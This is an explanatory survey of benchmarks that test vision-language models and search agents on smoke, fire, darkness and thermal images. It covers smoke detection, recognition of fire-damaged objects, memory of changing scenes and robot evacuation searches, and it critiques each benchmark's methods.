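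*WildFireVQA* (Habibpour, Alipour Talemi and colleagues, April 2026) is a much larger test. It asks 34 multiple-choice questions about each of 6,097 pairs of drone pictures from three planned burns, or 207,298 questions in total. The questions cover smoke, flames, vegetation, vehicles, the fire's position and flight safety.

The four models, from 2024 and 2025, received either the colour picture or the thermal one. In half the tests they also got a short text giving the lowest and highest temperatures, their spread, and the shares of the picture hotter than 200 °C and 400 °C. Random guessing would score 29.0%.

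| Model | Colour | Colour with temperatures | Thermal | Thermal with temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.3% | 54.8% | 33.0% | 38.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 52.7% | 51.9% | 38.7% | 41.2% |
| MiniCPM-V2 | 49.5% | 45.7% | 36.1% | 34.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 45.8% | 47.7% | 34.2% | 39.2% |

With the thermal picture alone, the models were only 4 to 10 points better than guessing, partly because many of the questions concern plants, roads or vehicles, which are easier to make out in colour. The models received one picture at a time, so the scores do not measure how well they could combine thermal and colour pictures.

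The temperature text helped Qwen3-VL and InternVL2 in both settings, but it made MiniCPM-V2 worse. Some of the gain required no understanding of the picture, because two of the 34 questions are about how much of the scene is above 200 or 400 °C, and the text includes those percentages. If a camera stores temperatures, ordinary software can calculate these percentages exactly. A VLM is more useful for questions that software cannot answer from the numbers alone.

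#### Checking the answers about hidden fire

The stored temperatures can also reveal a fire that smoke hides from the colour camera. WildFireVQA counts a connected area as a hotspot if every pixel is at least 200 °C, it covers at least five pixels and it is at least as large as a circle 0.75 metres in radius. This definition makes answers about hotspots reproducible, but other questions still require judgement. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the initial answers, which people and automatic rules then checked.

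In June 2026, the same team tested this kind of labelling in *FlameVQA* (Habibpour, Spodnik and colleagues, 2026). They compared automatically produced answers with those of one trained annotator on seven difficult questions, using pictures from the smokiest of the three burns. Agreement was 70.8% across 12,733 answers, but only 36.1% on whether there was active fire despite heavy smoke and 46.0% on how much of the scene smoke covered.

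If the question about fire had only two options, 36.1% would be worse than chance, which would suggest a different understanding of the question rather than random mistakes. Because there was only one annotator, we can't know how often two people would agree. WildFireVQA's answers went through more checks, so the 36.1% does not apply to them directly, but it is still a good reason to have several people review the questions about heavy smoke before relying on any model's score.

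### Wildfire smoke as the thing to find

High scores for smoke detection are no evidence that a model can identify what is behind smoke. As smoke thickens, it usually becomes easier for a wildfire watcher to detect but harder for a search crew to see through. A model could recognise smoke in every picture and still miss every casualty that the smoke partly hides.

Qi, Li and Barnes (2026), in *SmokeBench*, tested detection on 5,046 pictures with smoke and 1,000 without, all from fixed cameras in Southern California. Their benchmark shares its name with the smoke-machine dataset of Jin and colleagues but has no connection with it. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to do four things:

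- Classification: decide whether the whole picture contains smoke.
- Tiles: answer the same question for each of 12 separate pieces of the picture.
- Grid: name the cells that contain smoke in a picture divided into 25.
- Detection: draw a box around the smoke.

The next table shows how often five of the models classified a picture correctly, with pictures grouped by the area of the box around the smoke. The group with the smallest boxes goes up to 4,356 pixels, the area of a square 66 pixels wide.

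| Area of the smoke | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Idefics2-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,356 pixels | 52.9% | 44.1% | 48.2% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| Up to 11,232 | 72.7% | 60.8% | 59.6% | 23.2% | 10.3% |
| Up to 28,565 | 77.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 22.2% |
| Up to 83,157 | 83.1% | 77.3% | 57.5% | 46.3% | 28.4% |
| Over 83,157 | 93.1% | 88.2% | 70.9% | 68.6% | 56.9% |
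| No smoke | Not reported | Not reported | 49.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

Idefics2 found more smoke than the Qwen models, but it also reported smoke in half of the clear pictures. Averaging its accuracies on pictures with and without smoke gives about 55%, compared with 68% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4o found the most smoke, but its false alarm rate is unknown without results on clear pictures.

Even with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 1.8% false-alarm rate, a camera that takes a picture every minute would produce about 26 false alarms a day. The model would also miss nine out of ten of the smallest plumes, which matter most for early warning.

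#### Size and contrast

Qi and colleagues also grouped the pictures by contrast:

contrast = (brightness of smoke − brightness of background) ÷ brightness of background

Smoke with an average brightness of 110 against a background of 100 has a contrast of 0.10, which falls in the second-highest of their five groups. They conclude that contrast matters much less than plume size. GPT-4o's results support this. Its score rose only from 73.9% at the lowest contrast to 78.1% at the highest, but it rose 40 points from the smallest plumes to the largest.

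Contrast still noticeably affected some models. From the lowest-contrast group to the highest, accuracy rose by 20 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The measure may understate the effect, because a rectangular box around an irregular plume includes some clear background. A tester should vary size and contrast separately, for example by adding the same plume to a photograph at several sizes and densities.

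#### Finding where the smoke is

The models located smoke best when they received the tiles one by one. The overlap (IoU) between the tiles they chose and the correct ones averaged 0.44 to 0.48 for the three models tested. When they had to name cells on a grid over the whole picture, the best result was 0.18, from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Cropping may help because a small plume fills more of a tile than of the full picture, so more image tokens cover it. But each picture then needs 12 answers, any of which could be a false alarm.

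Results were much worse for drawing boxes around the smoke. The general-purpose models Idefics2, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 all had a mean IoU of 0.000. Failure to see the smoke cannot alone explain this, because even a box around the entire picture would score above zero. The models probably returned no boxes, or boxes in a form that the scoring program could not use. Grounding DINO, the detector from the Fire360 tests, reached 0.245, while YOLOv8n, a small specialised smoke detector, reached 0.773. For a fixed wildfire camera, the specialised detector is the obvious choice for locating smoke.

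#### Understanding a scene with fire or smoke

SAFIRE, from September 2026, goes beyond detection and tests whether models can tell what is burning, how dangerous it is and what may happen next. Its models, which include Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 from 2026, are newer than those in SmokeBench. Li and colleagues found that average accuracy varied widely between kinds of scene. It was 71.2% for gas stoves and 68.5% for candles, but 54.7% for burning incense, where smoke often dominates the picture. Barbecues were almost as hard, at 55.9%, so smoke is not the only difficulty.

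Li and colleagues also measured how much the images contributed. In the main tests, the prompt includes the name of the scene, such as "residential fire". Qwen3.5-9B scored 64.9% with the name and the image, 39.2% with the name alone and 29.3% with neither. Adding the image to the name therefore raised accuracy by 25.7 points, and the name gave away some of the answers. However, removing the name while keeping the image lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, so the name was not the main reason for the model's score.

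Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference, lowering Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 2.7 points and raising Qwen3-VL-32B's by 0.3. Fine-tuning was more useful, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 63.0% to 70.8%. Li and colleagues kept all the questions about an image in the same data split, so the model had not trained on the test images. Accuracy rose for all 20 kinds of scene and all ten skills.

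People scored 82.5% on a sample of 700 questions, well above any model. Some of the benchmark's answers are wrong, which may have lowered this score. When Li and colleagues tested eight models on a smaller set with corrected answers, the models scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher than on the full benchmark, though the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

### Which failures recur

Models give default answers on both dark and thermal images, such as "black" or "living room" for dark images and "37 °C" or "11" for thermal ones. Testers can look for this by comparing how often a model gives each answer with how often that answer is correct. Accuracy alone could hide the problem if the default is the correct answer to many of the test questions.

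Models also missed objects in all three conditions. They overlooked furniture in the dark, undercounted people in thermal images and failed to detect small plumes of smoke. But poor images do not always make a model cautious. Idefics2 raised false alarms in half of the clear pictures, and the Fire360 poster describes models inventing objects behind smoke. Each condition needs its own count of misses and false alarms.

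Larger models do not reliably solve these problems either. Qwen2.5-VL-32B detected less smoke than the 7B version, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters estimated temperatures at given coordinates less accurately than Qwen2.5-VL-8B. Gemini 3 Pro estimated temperatures clearly more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models may do better even where larger ones do not.

Other failures are specific to one condition and need different remedies. Models lose an object's colour mainly in the dark, where a lamp may help more than image enhancement. They misread temperature scales only in thermal images, and software can avoid this by taking the value directly from the camera. Whether they miss a distant plume depends on its size in the image, so a longer lens or analysing the image in separate tiles could help. None of these remedies would make a person behind dense smoke visible to an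 ordinary camera.

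## Recognising objects and scenes after they have changed

A room fire can blacken a red helmet's visor and strip the helmet of its colour and shine. Suppose a tester gives a model a clean picture of a red helmet and a picture of a burnt room from another scene, and asks which region of the room contains the helmet. Even in clear air, a pipe or a lamp can look more like the helmet in the clean picture than the burnt helmet does.

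Transformed object retrieval (TOR), the fifth Fire360 task, mainly tests matching, because the model receives the clean picture together with the question and so has nothing to recall. In the conference abstract, however, Tiwari and colleagues present it as a test of episodic memory, the recall of particular past experiences. Other benchmarks come closer to testing memory, though none involves fire.

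### How TOR works

Tiwari and colleagues use 50 clean reference pictures in 20 categories, such as helmets, hoses and air tanks. The damaged objects to find are 154 targets in 87 panoramic frames, each from a different video. For each target, the test has four steps:

1. The detector Grounding DINO proposes candidate regions in the frame, 36.2 on average.
2. The model under test converts the reference picture and each candidate region into lists of numbers called embeddings.
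3. A program calculates the cosine similarity between the reference and each candidate.
4. The candidate with the highest similarity is the answer. It counts as correct if its overlap (IoU) with the true box is above 0.5.

The cosine similarity of a reference r and a candidate c is:

similarity = (r · c) ÷ (‖r‖ × ‖c‖)

The top part, r · c, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. ‖r‖ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if no position has a nonzero entry in both.

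Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and few have a simple meaning. For illustration, suppose there are only three, for roundness, redness and shine, and the clean helmet is (4, 4, 2), which has a length of 6. The frame has three candidates:

| Candidate | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt helmet | (4, 0, 0) | 16 ÷ (6 × 4) | 0.67 |
| Rusty pipe | (2, 1, 2) | 16 ÷ (6 × 3) | 0.89 |
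| Broken glass | (0, 0, 5) | 10 ÷ (6 × 5) | 0.33 |

The model picks the pipe. The helmet is still round, but it has lost the colour and shine that accounted for much of its embedding. A better model would give more weight to features that survive a fire, such as shape.

Without the pipe, the model would pick the helmet, but the answer would still count as wrong if the candidate box overlapped too little with the true one.

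The TOR procedure always returns a region, and every frame contains its target, as in Fire360's localization task. TOR therefore can't measure how often a model would point to a "helmet" in a room that has none.

### Results and main errors

| | Correct | Main error | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | Choosing similar-looking objects, such as pipes and ladders | 30% |
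| BLIP-2 | 35.1% | Confusing materials, such as plastic and metal | 20% |
| CLIP | 32.5% | Missing objects behind smoke or debris | 25% |

CLIP is a 2021 model that turns pictures and text into comparable embeddings. The project page also lists two retrieval systems, CoLLM at 35.7% and MCoT-RE at 33.5%.

All of these scores are far above chance, since picking one of 36 regions at random would be right about 3% of the time. TOR is therefore better evidence that the models used the images than Fire360's question-answering scores are. GPT-4o correctly identified about seven more targets than BLIP-2, which is too few to rank the two with confidence, and about 67 fewer than people did.

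The scores of CLIP, BLIP-2 and CoLLM correspond exactly to 50, 54 and 55 correct answers out of 154. The GPT-4o and human scores do not correspond to a whole number of correct answers, so they are probably averages over several runs or several people.

Each model's main error explains only a minority of its failures. CLIP's main error has little to do with fire damage, because smoke would hide an intact glove just as well. Tiwari and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between TOR errors and question-answering results, and suggest that both tasks expose the models' weakness in locating things in poor images. A low TOR score could therefore come from poor visibility as well as changes in the object.

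### What the TOR score leaves open

A model cannot retrieve a target that the detector missed. The score is therefore the product of two others:

TOR accuracy = detector recall × matching accuracy

Detector recall is the share of targets for which at least one candidate region overlaps the true box well enough. Matching accuracy is how often the model picks such a region when there is one. Tiwari and colleagues report neither. If recall was 50%, GPT-4o matched 80% of the targets that had a suitable region, which would be close to the human score. If recall was 90%, it matched only 44% of them. A fire service would need a better detector in the first case and a better matching model in the second.

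It is also unclear whether people had to choose from the detector's regions, as the models did, or could search the whole frame. If they chose from the same regions, the detector's recall must have been at least 83.5%, so most of the models' errors were in matching. If they searched the whole frame, part of the gap comes from the detector. Calculating the recall from the candidate boxes would settle this, as would rerunning the test with the true box added to every list of candidates.

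It is also unclear how Tiwari and colleagues calculated a similarity for GPT-4o. The method requires embeddings, which they say they obtained through OpenAI's API. But OpenAI lists only text-embedding models for its embeddings service, and GPT-4o is not among them. GPT-4o may have described each region in words, and a text model may then have compared the descriptions. That would test how well GPT-4o describes burnt objects, and the comparison would miss anything the descriptions left out.

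Alternatively, GPT-4o may have chosen a region directly. The sample prompt for TOR is to find the damaged region that matches a clean helmet, and it includes the hint "Rule out pipes." If the scored prompts included this hint, GPT-4o had help that CLIP and BLIP-2 could not use, and still often chose pipes. The expected answer to the sample prompt is "Degraded helmet, 60% soot", which contains no location and so could not be scored by IoU.

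Anyone who trains a model on Fire360 should also check which videos the TOR frames come from. The 87 frames come from 87 different videos, but the test set has only 46 videos, so at least 41 frames must come from videos meant for training or validation. This does not affect the published results, because those models were not trained on Fire360.

A useful control would be to repeat the test with the wrong reference picture, such as a hose when the target is a helmet. If the model still picks the helmet about as often, it is probably choosing whatever stands out in the frame. This control serves the same purpose as the no-image baseline in question answering.

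#### Damage by severity

TOR gives one score for all levels of damage, from soot to melting. A follow-up paper, *Feature Recovery for Object Understanding After Irreversible Fire Damage* (Tiwari, Stoica and colleagues, 2026), separates these levels. Its TRACE benchmark has about 21,400 synthetic scenes based on real images and shows 499 objects as they go from intact to badly damaged. It also tests detection separately from retrieval.

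From the mildest level of damage to the most severe, the detector RF-DETR lost 71% of its score, and InternVL3.5's rate of correct first choices in retrieval fell from 93.85% to 28.11%. A score like GPT-4o's 39.8% on TOR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the targets had melted and how many were just dirty. Fire360's annotation format has a field for damage severity, so it should be possible to break down TOR scores in a similar way.

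Training on paired features of intact and damaged objects improved retrieval by an average of 12.5% in relative terms, with larger gains for severe damage. A gain of that size would still raise a score of 28.11% to only about 31.6%. The damage in TRACE is also synthetic, so a model could learn the look of simulated damage rather than real charring.

### Matching is not memory

A firefighter has no picture of an intact helmet to compare with a charred one, so recognising it takes memory. This memory is mostly general knowledge of what helmets look like and how plastic burns, and does not require recalling a particular event. TOR supplies the intact helmet's appearance, so the model only has to work out how fire could have changed it. The preprint's abstract calls this "transformation-invariant recognition", which is more accurate than the conference version's description.

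A real memory test would show the helmet early in a long video, remove it and ask about it after the fire. *S-EMBER* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, is closer to such a test. It has 388 hours of everyday video from smart glasses, and a model must recall past events as the video streams in, without access to the whole file.

Models have trouble working out what has changed even when they don't have to remember anything. *VisualTrans* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a model the first and last frames of a first-person video together. The videos show tasks such as stacking blocks or tidying a desk, and the model answers questions such as how many new food items are on a plate or where the rightmost object has gone. Of 17 models from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 59.96%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.93%, GPT-4o 36.22% and the best open model, InternVL3-78B, 35.01%.

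The scores varied greatly by type of question:

| Question | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the overall layout changed? | 84.0% | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| How many objects appeared or disappeared? | 79.4% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| What is the last step needed? | 78.6% | 78.6% | 45.2% |
| Which action caused the change? | 62.8% | 55.8% | 36.0% |
| Where did a particular object go? | 58.3% | 48.2% | 30.4% |
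| Which picture could come in between? | 23.9% | 54.5% | 31.8% |

On the last type, o3 did no better than guessing among four options, which is odd because it was good at choosing the final step. Ji and colleagues found that models mixed up the numbering of pictures when they received five or six at once, which could explain some of these errors. Testers who give a model several views of a building should therefore check that it can identify which view is which.

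Models also failed to find objects whose surroundings had changed. In one example, a model identified a purple bowl when the bowls stood apart but could not find the same undamaged bowl in a stack. In a burnt room, both the object and its surroundings change, so either change could cause a failure.

These results may overstate o3's ability, because Ji and colleagues used o3 to screen the pictures. It removed about 15% of the pairs for blur, blocked views or too little change, and may have removed some that it would have got wrong. The screening also means that VisualTrans provides little evidence about performance on poor images. The benchmark nominally has 472 questions, but the published percentages fit a total of 497, so the scored set probably differed slightly from the released one.

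### Keeping track of a changing scene

Liao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SpaMEM*, test whether a model can keep an inventory of a home up to date. They simulated 1,000 houses in which a program adds, moves and removes small objects, such as mugs and phones, usually over more than 25 steps. The models are open ones from 2024 and 2025, and they do not choose where to look. They answer questions at three levels:

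- Perception: the model receives a single picture and lists the objects on one piece of furniture.
- Text-supported memory: it receives the current picture and a perfect written history of the scene.
- Visual memory: it receives only the pictures, in order.

The score for object lists is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed objects that are really there) and recall (the share of objects present that the model listed):

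F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a room has ten objects and a model lists eight, of which four are right, its precision is 0.5, its recall 0.4 and its F1 0.44. The table gives the F1 for recognising objects when the questions came after each step:

| Model | Single picture | With written history | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
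| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

The models could copy most of the answer from the written history when it was provided. Without it, the models scored from 0.07 to 0.19. Adding a depth map, which gives the distance to each surface, made almost no difference.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust visual memory. They may be right, but the models score so low on single pictures that forgetting cannot be the only cause of their errors. A model that recognises only a third of the objects in a picture has few objects to remember. To separate the two problems, a tester could let the model write notes after each picture and then answer from the notes alone. If it did as badly as with the pictures, the main problem would be perception, but if it did much better, the problem would be keeping visual information over time.

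The hardest task was to list the places an object had been, such as a drawer, then a shelf, then a bed. No model scored above 0.20 out of 1, even with the written history, and all of them scored 0.00 from pictures. A crew's equipment also moves during an incident, so a model with this weakness could report an air tank's old position as its current one.

Models scored higher on noticing removals, at around 0.6 from pictures alone, but they may have earned most of those points by correctly reporting no removals on steps where nothing had been removed. Nearly every model got almost the same score, and the spread of results is what one would expect if each step scored either 0 or 1. As with casualties, evaluators should report separately how often a model notices a real change.

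The practical lesson for a fire service is to store facts such as "room 3 searched, nobody found" as text that people can check, rather than rely on a model to retain them from video. However, the written histories in SpaMEM were perfect, whereas a log from a real incident would have errors or gaps.

### Noticing that a record is out of date

A correct written record can become wrong within minutes. If a crew logs a staircase as safe and it then collapses, a model given the log and the current camera image has to select which to rely on.

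Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, reduce this problem to a game. An agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid of safe ice and deadly holes. It has 64 written memories, one per square, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". Some squares then change from ice to hole or hole to ice, which makes 9% to 14% of the memories wrong on average. The agent receives the current grid as either a text list or a colour-coded picture and judges whether each memory is still correct.

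Sun and Zhang used F1 instead of accuracy to measure how well models find outdated memories, because such memories are rare. They tested six models on 50 grids for each of three patterns of change.

When the grid was given as text, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1 all had an average F1 above 0.88, while two small InternVL3 models scored about 0.22 and 0.31. When it was given as a picture, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped by 0.134, GPT-4o by 0.598, and GLM-5.1 by 0.830, which left GLM-5.1 at 0.067. Qwen's score shows that the picture contained the necessary information.

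GLM-5.1 seems to have made little use of the picture. When a memory described a square as safe, GLM-5.1 marked the memory as outdated 4.5% of the time if the square was now a hole and 5.0% of the time if it was still safe. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 92.5% and 1.4%. GLM-5.1 also reported complete confidence in every judgement, and sometimes described a dark hole as light blue ice because the memory described it that way. This resembles answering from a language prior, except that the wrong expectation comes from the agent's own records.

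A model can also be better at noticing changes in one direction than in the other. On grids with clusters of changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed 94.5% of the safe squares that had become holes but only 63.6% of the holes that had become safe. This imbalance is the safer one for a fire crew, who lose time if the model misses a cleared corridor but can die if it misses a collapsed floor. Sun and Zhang did not find the same pattern in every model, so a tester has to measure both directions.

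#### When old information is worse than none

Sun and Zhang then had four models cross the grid, with the current grid always available as text. Each model crossed with all the memories, with only those left after it had removed the ones it judged outdated, and with none. The table shows how often the agent died on grids with clusters of changes:

| Model | All memories | After removing outdated ones | No memories |
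|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

The agents had correct information about every hole, so GPT-4o was walking into holes listed in its own prompt. Outdated memories made this far more common. Its fatal runs averaged 8.5 steps with all the memories and 12.7 with none, which suggests that it followed the memories straight into danger.

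Removing outdated memories helped every model, but having no memories was at least as safe, partly because the agents could see the whole grid and had little need for memory. In a smoke-filled building, where a camera shows only the next few metres, discarding an old floor plan could do far more harm.

GPT-4o still chose bad moves when Sun and Zhang removed exactly the outdated memories for it. Its success rate stayed within two percentage points of what it achieved when it relied on its own judgements about which were outdated, so better detection of outdated memories would not have solved the whole problem.

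In a smaller trial with pictures, removing memories gave no consistent benefit. Qwen3.6-Plus did well with or without removal, while the other models often misjudged which memories to remove. The results show that this failure exists, but not how often it would happen at a fire, because the game has clear colours, labelled squares and no smoke.

### A test that separates the abilities

A training centre could find out where a model fails by using the same objects and rooms throughout and adding one difficulty at a time. It would photograph a burnt room twice from the same position, once with an intact helmet on the floor and once with a damaged one in the same place. The test would then have four stages:

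| Ability | What the model receives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | A clean picture of the helmet, and the room with the intact helmet | Where is the helmet? |
| Matching | The same clean picture, and the room with the damaged helmet | Where is the helmet? |
| Remembering | The clean picture, then 20 unrelated pictures, then the room with the damaged helmet | Where is the helmet from the first picture? |
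| Updating | A written record of where the helmet was, and the room as it is now | Is the record still correct, and where is the helmet now? |

Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 helmets in the seeing stage, 60 in the matching stage and 45 in the remembering stage. Poor visibility and clutter then account for 10 failures, the damage for about 30 more and the delay for about 15 more. A better camera could help mainly with the first 10. A single combined test would give only the remembering score, so evaluators could not tell which of these problems to fix.

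Some rooms should contain no helmet, and the model should be able to answer "not here". *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) similarly includes both matching and non-matching pairs in a simpler test, which asks whether shapes in two pictures are the same after being moved or turned. The shapes always stay fully in view, so hidden parts cannot explain an error. The tester should likewise show some damaged helmets in clear air, where smoke cannot explain an error.

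In the remembering stage, the tester should repeat the questions with the model's own notes in place of the earlier pictures. Some models could fail to retain details from a picture but answer well from a written description of it.

The updating stage should include records that are still true as well as outdated ones, because otherwise a model could succeed by rejecting every record. It should also cover hazards that have appeared or cleared since the record was made, such as a staircase that has collapsed or a blocked corridor that is now open, and score the two kinds of change separately. The tester should repeat the questions with the current scene described in text, to show whether the model misreads the image or relies too heavily on the record. The test should also require the model to choose a route, because a model that correctly marks the staircase record as outdated may still send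 a firefighter up the stairs.

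## Testing agents that search dark or smoke-filled buildings

A robot searching a building can move closer or look again, but in most tests so far, the model can't choose what it sees. Even when Park and colleagues asked about whole walks through dark homes, they kept the camera path fixed, so neither GPT-4o nor people could go back to a corner they had missed.

Moving closer can make objects much easier to recognise. La Malfa and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B on 360 pictures from a simulated robot's camera. It recognised 50% of the objects that covered 200 to 400 pixels and 78% of those that covered 1,600 to 6,400. Each time the distance halves, an object covers about four times as many pixels, so one that covers 300 pixels at 4 metres covers about 4,800 at 1 metre. In a smoke-filled building, moving closer also leaves less smoke between the camera and the object.

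An agent, meaning a model that chooses its own actions, can also fail by not looking in the right place. It cannot map an object it never saw or choose a room it never entered. A single-picture test can't reveal these failures because somebody has already pointed the camera at the right place.

### How EMRD works

*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (EMRD) tests the whole search. La Malfa and colleagues first published it in August 2026 with one simulated office, and later expanded it to 16 buildings and 11 models. Eight are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The three closed-weight models are Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

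The model controls a robot during an evacuation alarm and is told to explore every room, map the objects, and then pick the safest room as a gathering point. The buildings are four homes, four offices, four clinics and four schools, each with four to six rooms. None has people in it, so EMRD does not measure whether an agent would find a casualty.

At each step, the agent receives one picture, its position relative to the start and a message about whether its last action worked. It can turn 90 degrees, go to an object or doorway in the picture, or end the search. It has ten actions per room. A simple program with advance knowledge of each building saw at least 95.8% of the objects within this limit, so the limit doesn't explain why an agent misses a room.

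The scores cover four stages:

- Explore: the share of rooms the agent entered and the share of objects it saw.
- Map: the share of seen objects that its final map lists with the right category and room.
- Remember: the share of objects it had ever written down that are still in the final map.
- Decide: whether the chosen room was a good one.

Each stage is scored only on what the previous one made possible. If an agent sees 50 of 100 objects and maps 40 of them correctly, it gets 50% for exploring and 80% for mapping. An object counts as seen, whether or not the model noticed it, if it covers at least 200 pixels in one picture and, in smoke or darkness, passes a calculated visibility threshold.

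When choosing the final room, the agent has to consider hazards (such as knives and toasters), whether the room is a corridor, how many doorways people must cross to reach it, and its floor area. One room beats another if it is better on at least one of these points and worse on none. A choice is good if no other room beats it.

La Malfa and colleagues used two memory set-ups. In the notes set-up, a program stores the model's written map and returns it at every step, along with the current picture and a record of the last three steps. In the full-history set-up, the model keeps every earlier picture and message but has no stored map. It must write the map from scratch every ten steps, and the researchers then delete that answer so that the model can't copy it.

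Of the 5,552 episodes, or complete searches, 1,680 took place in normal conditions, 3,696 involved smoke, darkness or inaccurate movement, and 176 were repeats to check how much the results varied.

### One search of a four-room home

In one published example, Qwen3-VL-235B searched a home while keeping notes. The home had four rooms, so the agent was allowed 40 actions. It started at position (0, 0) with an empty map. It recorded the first room as R1, with a bed and a sofa, then added R2, a kitchenette with a toaster and a fridge, and R3, a bedroom. At step 11, it reported that it had entered R4, another kitchenette. Its map now had four rooms, the number given in its instructions, and soon afterwards it chose R3 as the gathering point.

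However, the toaster in R4 had exactly the same coordinates as the one in R2, and only one room in this home has a toaster. The agent had almost certainly returned to the same kitchen and recorded it as a new room, so it had entered at most three of the four rooms. The bed in R3 was at (0, 0), where the agent started, so R3 may have been the first room again.

A bedroom is the best gathering point in this home, so the choice may well have been right. But the agent had left at least one room unsearched, even though it still had most of its actions available.

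This mistake seems to be common. With notes, GPT-6 Sol entered 70% of the rooms, or about 3.5 in a building with five. It also gave an average of 1.3 extra names to rooms it had already recorded, for a total of about 4.8 names. It ended the search early in 74% of episodes, probably often because it believed it had entered every room. With full history, it gave only 0.1 extra names per episode, stopped early in 10% of episodes and entered 93% of the rooms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar pattern.

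### Results in normal conditions

The table gives results for the three closed-weight models and three of the open-weight ones. All columns are for searches with notes, except the one for maps with full history.

| Model | Rooms entered | Objects seen | Seen objects mapped, notes | Seen objects mapped, full history | Good choice among entered rooms | Same, choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
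| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 80% | 90% | 88% | 74% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 57% | 77% | 43% | 64% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70% | 59% | 64% | 59% | 55% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62% | 48% | 65% | 49% | 73% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51% | 38% | 59% | 28% | 80% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 41% | 31% | 49% | 22% | 72% | 76% |

Gemini 4 Argon was clearly the best at exploring and mapping. Judged against every room in the building, it also made a good choice more often than Qwen3-VL-235B, in 74% of episodes compared with 61%. Its advantage over random choice was 32 points, compared with Qwen's 13. Without these adjustments Qwen appears to have chosen better, but it entered only half the rooms, and a random choice is more often good when there are fewer options.

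The low mapping scores with full history come partly from objects that were never mapped and partly from objects that were mapped but later dropped. Of every 100 objects that Claude Sonnet 5.5 saw, about 42 were in its last map, about 13 were only in earlier maps, and about 45 were never in any map. Better memory would help only with the 13 that were dropped.

Full history helped Claude and GPT-6 Sol explore, while notes helped them keep a fuller map. A fire service might want both benefits, but La Malfa and colleagues did not test full history and notes together.

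The choice of room also depended on where the search began. When Gemini 4 Argon started from two different rooms in the same building, it picked the same gathering point 62% of the time. Mistral Small 24B did so only 11% of the time and chose its starting room in 70% of episodes. If two robots using that model entered through different doors, they could send people to different places.

### What darkness and smoke changed

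La Malfa and colleagues ran each model from 48 starting points under each kind of stress and compared the results with those of normal searches from the same points. Smoke visibility is again the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Condition | Objects seen, open-weight | Objects seen, closed-weight | Seen objects mapped, open-weight | Seen objects mapped, closed-weight |
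|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal score | 39% | 65% | 55% | 77% |
| Mild darkness | −2 | −4 | −8 | −9 |
| Strong darkness | −7 | −12 | −28 | −31 |
| Smoke, 10 m visibility | 0 | −1 | −5 | −4 |
| Smoke, 5 m visibility | −8 | −14 | −8 | −6 |
| Smoke, 2.5 m visibility | −25 | −39 | −16 | −14 |

Dense smoke mainly reduced what the agents saw. Strong darkness mainly reduced how much of it they recorded correctly.

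Multiplying the two scores gives a rough estimate of the share of a building's objects that are mapped correctly. For the closed-weight models, this is 0.65 × 0.77, or 50%, in normal conditions. It falls to 24% in strong darkness and 16% in dense smoke. If darkness had affected only what the agents saw, the estimate would have been 41%. The equivalent figure for smoke is 20%, so most of the loss in smoke happens before the model has anything to interpret.

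Many of the objects missed in the dark were already in the picture, so a model that handles dark, grainy images better could record more of them. In dense smoke, the robot has to get closer or use a sensor that works through smoke.

But the division between the two depends on the visibility threshold. A dark object that barely passes that threshold counts as seen, even if a person could not name it from the same picture. La Malfa and colleagues did not test people, so we can't tell how often this happened.

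The agents seem to have partly made up for the smoke by moving around. In dense smoke they saw 60–64% fewer objects than in clear air, while the count from fixed viewpoints fell by about 75%. In strong darkness the agents saw 18% fewer objects, compared with about 11% fewer from fixed viewpoints, which suggests that the agents also explored less thoroughly in the dark. The comparison is rough because the fixed viewpoints covered only four of the buildings.

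Inaccurate movement did much less harm. Even when the robot's reported position drifted by a median of 0.88 metres by the end of a search, the closed-weight models placed objects only 0.23 metres less accurately on average. They had recorded many of the objects before much drift built up.

### Why a good choice can still be the wrong room

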